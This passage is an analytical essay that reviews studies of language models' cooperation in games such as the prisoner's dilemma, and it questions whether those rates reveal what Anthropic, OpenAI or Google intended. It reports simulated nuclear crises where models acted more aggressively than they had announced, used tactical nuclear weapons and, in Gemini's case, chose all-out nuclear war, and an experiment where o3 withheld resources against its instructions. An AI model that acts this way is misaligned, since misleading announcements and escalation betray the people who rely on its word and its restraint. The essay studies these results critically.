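With these payoffs, if a player defects and its partner then stops cooperating for good, the player gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round. A player can expect nine later rounds when the game has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, three when the chance is 25 per cent and a third of a round when it is 75 per cent, so cooperating gives a higher score in the first two cases but not in the last. The prompt told the models to maximise their score, so Gemini was following its instructions and GPT-4o mini was not.

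Tit for tat won Axelrod's tournament, but in this one it died out in the same phase as GPT-4o mini. Opening with cooperation was a losing move here for any player.

GPT-4o mini's explanations don't suggest much generosity either. In one, it mentioned the 75 per cent chance that the game would end, then decided to cooperate because this "could foster trust". It seems not to have taken in how short the game was. Gemini made a similar mistake in one of the rare cases where it cooperated, calculating that the match would last four rounds.

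The conclusion about OpenAI was soon out of date. In August 2025, a month before the date on the revised version of Payne and Alloui-Cros's paper, OpenAI released GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, the small reasoning models that hardly ever cooperated in Affonso's games. Those games were different from the tournament, but GPT-4o mini cooperated in them about half the time. A reader who concluded from the tournament that OpenAI's small models are trusting and then switched to GPT-5 Nano would have got the least cooperative of the 25 models Affonso tested.

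### Confounds and mediators

Google and OpenAI both sold chat models and reasoning models at the time of the tournament, but Payne and Alloui-Cros happened to pick a reasoning model from one company and a chat model from the other. The company and reasoning can each affect cooperation separately, so this choice made reasoning a confounder. Learning about the companies requires comparing chat models with chat models and reasoning models with reasoning models.

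In the other picture, reasoning is a mediator, a step through which a cause produces its effect. A company decides to give its models reasoning training, the training changes how they play, and they defect more. Google, for example, decided that its 2.5 models would think by default. If thinking makes them defect, then so did Google's decision, and removing the effect of reasoning would remove part of Google's effect on how they play.

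An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that company A's chat models cooperate 70 per cent of the time and its reasoning models 30 per cent, while company B's cooperate 60 and 20 per cent. Company A has released four chat models and one reasoning model, and company B has released one chat model and four reasoning models. The averages are then

A: (4 × 70 + 30) / 5 = 62 per cent

B: (60 + 4 × 20) / 5 = 28 per cent

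The averages differ by 34 points. The difference is only 10 points when reasoning is matched, and the other 24 arise because B releases more reasoning models.

Someone predicting what each company's next model will do, and knowing nothing else about it, should use the full gap and guess 62 for A and 28 for B, even though most of the gap passes through reasoning. If they learn that both new models will reason, they should guess 30 and 20.

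The 34 points don't show whether B aimed to make selfish models, because B may have wanted better mathematics and got the defection as a side effect. The matched gap of 10 points is better evidence, but it could equally come from a deliberate policy, a quirk of the training data or an instruction to human raters about something else.

Matching is harder in practice than in the example because reasoning training differs between companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 both reason before answering, yet in Yadav and colleagues' office experiment Gemini shared almost everything and o3 withheld most of it. Comparing only reasoning models therefore doesn't hold the training constant. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CoopEval* that recent studies report less cooperation from models with stronger reasoning. Either reasoning itself or the companies that train for it could produce that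 trend, so it doesn't show which is responsible.

A confound can also make two studies seem to confirm each other. Zúñiga Bolívar found GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of his four models and cites Payne and Alloui-Cros as independent support for the pattern "Gemini aggressive, OpenAI cooperative". But GPT-5.4 Mini answers without reasoning by default, as GPT-4o mini does, while both of his Gemini models reason. If he kept the defaults, both studies compared an OpenAI model that doesn't reason with a Gemini model that does.

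He also cites an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes that comes closer to comparing models with similar reasoning. They used the donor game, in which players decide whether to give to others based on how those others have treated third parties. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. All three are chat models, so OpenAI's lead over Google disappeared when none of the models reasoned. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that the newer generation of models explains the reversal. The game may matter just as much, because Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated less than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments.

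### From play to character, premise by premise

To get from a cooperation rate to a statement about what a company wanted, one needs five premises:

1. The company's models play the same way with thinking on and off.
2. Its small and large models play alike.
3. Its new releases play like its old ones.
4. The trait appears in other games.
5. The company intended it.

The trait also has to be less common among other companies' models to be evidence about this company in particular. The table applies the premises about thinking, size and release to the three companies with the most data. The one-shot figures come from Li and Shirado, and the rest come from Affonso.

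| | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Holds for two models: Haiku 4.5 at 40% without and 39% with, 3.7 Sonnet at 100% and 96% in one-shot games | Fails between two models: GPT-4o 95%, o1 16% in one-shot games | Mixed: 2.5 Flash hardly changed over ten rounds, but 2.0 Flash cooperated 96% and its Thinking version 3% in one-shot games |
| Size | Holds partly: larger models about 70%, Haiku about 40%, some of it due to opponents | Fails: GPT-4.1 54%, Mini 39%, Nano 15% | Holds for one pair: 3 Flash 57%, 3 Pro 56% |
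| Release | Holds from 4.5 to 4.6 | Fails: 54%, then 23%, then 48% for full-size models | Fails: 8% to 57% for Flash models, 56% to 36% for Pro |

Claude gives the strongest evidence of a developer's character. That evidence comes mainly from the larger 4.5 and 4.6 models, whose cooperation rate holds steady at 70 per cent, but none of these studies compared those models with thinking on and off. GPT fails all three tests. Gemini's results are too uneven to describe with a single level of cooperation.

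Even if overall cooperation rates change, a trait could still persist in how models respond to their partners. Payne and Alloui-Cros's strongest claims are about such responses. They measured how often each model cooperated right after it had cooperated and its partner had defected. In the tournament with all three companies, Claude 3 Haiku did so 62.6 per cent of the time, GPT-4o mini 47.3 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.1 per cent. These rates are the basis for calling Claude forgiving and Gemini strict. However, such defections were rare, and Gemini still cooperated in 92.5 per cent of its moves in that tournament, only three points less than the other two.

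In Affonso's later figures, Claude models are still strict but no longer forgiving. All six that he tested cooperated less than 9 per cent of the time after a partner's defection. His measure includes rounds in which both players had defected, but Claude 3 Haiku had cooperated 39.7 per cent of the time even after those. The opponents also differed, though hardly enough to explain such a drop. Gemini stayed unforgiving, at 2.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 forgave even less often, at 1.5 per cent. Since Claude and GPT models are now unforgiving too, the trait can't be distinctive of Google.

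In one setting, Zúñiga Bolívar's simulations seem to show more stability. He compared his models with figures that Willis and colleagues had published for older ones. With plain instructions and equal starting numbers, cooperative strategies took over in 53 per cent of runs for both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Mini, and in 49 per cent for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash also reached 49 per cent, though, so the measure hardly separates the companies. But when two-thirds of the agents started out aggressive, aggression took over in 66 per cent of runs for GPT-4o and only 22 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini.

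### Other games: a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested whether the characters carry over to a very different game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. The action didn't have to match the announcement.

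Payne reports "striking parallels" with the 2025 characters, but the details don't support this very well. Claude, which was forgiving in 2025, used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, more than either rival. It kept its word 84 per cent of the time when little was at stake, but once the crisis turned nuclear, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced.

Gemini seemed coldly calculating in 2025 but later became erratic. Its actions matched its announcements only half the time, and it was the only model to deliberately choose all-out nuclear war.

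When a crisis had no deadline, GPT-5.2 held back and lost all four of its games against the other two models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight, and its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. The complaint about OpenAI's player in 2025 was that it ignored the approaching end of a game, but GPT-5.2 responded to the end more than any other model in the study.

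Payne himself calls the personalities "highly context-dependent" and accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of a scenario's story. Each model also played only 12 games against rivals. Loose descriptions make the parallels easier to find. The 2025 abstract calls Claude the "most forgiving reciprocator", while the 2026 paper recalls it as a flexible and sophisticated strategist, a description that fits a hawk as well as a diplomat.

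Eight of the options were concessions, and no model from any of the three companies chose one during the tournament. This could be a trait of current models in general or a result of how Payne set up the game.

The premise about games also fails within the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model in Zúñiga Bolívar's simulations, but it defected in every one-round game that Kundu and colleagues gave it, even against a partner they described as deciding exactly as it did.

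### What the companies have published about their aims

How a model plays is some evidence for every premise of the argument except the one about the developer's intention. The best public evidence of intention is what the companies have written about how their models should behave.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to be useful to society and to the people it serves or represents, without acting unethically or deceptively. Anthropic compares Claude to a person who has good values and is very good at their job. In a summary of the document, it adds that Claude has to weigh the wishes of several "principals", meaning Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude and the people who use it.

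Anthropic wants Claude to care about society and to work on people's behalf, so Claude has reason both to contribute to a public pot and to win points for someone it represents. It would fit both aims if it shared when playing for nobody in particular and bargained hard for a client. Most of the games don't specify whom the model is playing for, so a high cooperation rate is compatible with Anthropic's stated aims but isn't something Anthropic asked for. Claude fought in Payne's crisis game, which did give it someone to represent.

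Another problem is that Anthropic published this version in January 2026, after it had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which cooperated about as often as their successors. We therefore can't simply treat the 2026 text as the instructions behind the 2025 models. This doesn't refute Affonso's idea that the principles caused the cooperation, because Anthropic had already worked with written principles for years.

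OpenAI puts more weight on following instructions. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the company's framework as one that "prioritizes user and developer control" within set boundaries. The *Model Spec* (2025) has some fixed rules, along with defaults that users or developers can override. It also lists "misaligned goals" as a risk, which covers models that pursue the wrong objective because they misunderstood the task.

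By that standard, GPT-4o mini's cooperation in the 75 per cent tournament was an error, because the prompt had told it to maximise its score. A ruthless model would have been closer to OpenAI's published aims than the one the press called too nice. o3's withholding in the office experiment was also an error, because Yadav and colleagues had told it to maximise the whole group's revenue. OpenAI says it wants a model that plays the game its user sets, and one can't tell from a cooperation rate alone whether OpenAI has succeeded.

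OpenAI's documents use fairness in two senses, and neither determines how many of 100 points a model should give a stranger. *Introducing the Model Spec*, from 2024, lists "Encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate" among the default behaviours. Next to "discourage hate", fairness sounds like a rule about how to treat people in conversation. According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the wording later changed from encouraging these values to upholding them. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, fairness means that people should be able to understand why an AI treats them as it does.

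To tell whether Gemini's play reflects the character Google wants, one would need a similar statement from Google about that character. Technical guides such as *Gemini thinking* explain how to set the amount of reasoning and don't include one. Until someone compares such a statement with Gemini's play, calling Google's models ruthless describes some of their moves but isn't evidence that Google planned them.

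Affonso goes too far in the other direction when he writes that training produces dispositions that "neither the developer nor the deployer has explicitly chosen". His data can't show whether anyone chose them. He also credits Claude's cooperation to Anthropic's written principles, which Anthropic did choose. The two claims are consistent only if Anthropic chose the principles but not the cooperation rate they produced. That is plausible, but only the company could confirm it, by publishing whether it measured cooperation during training, what rate it hoped for and what it changed when a model missed that rate.
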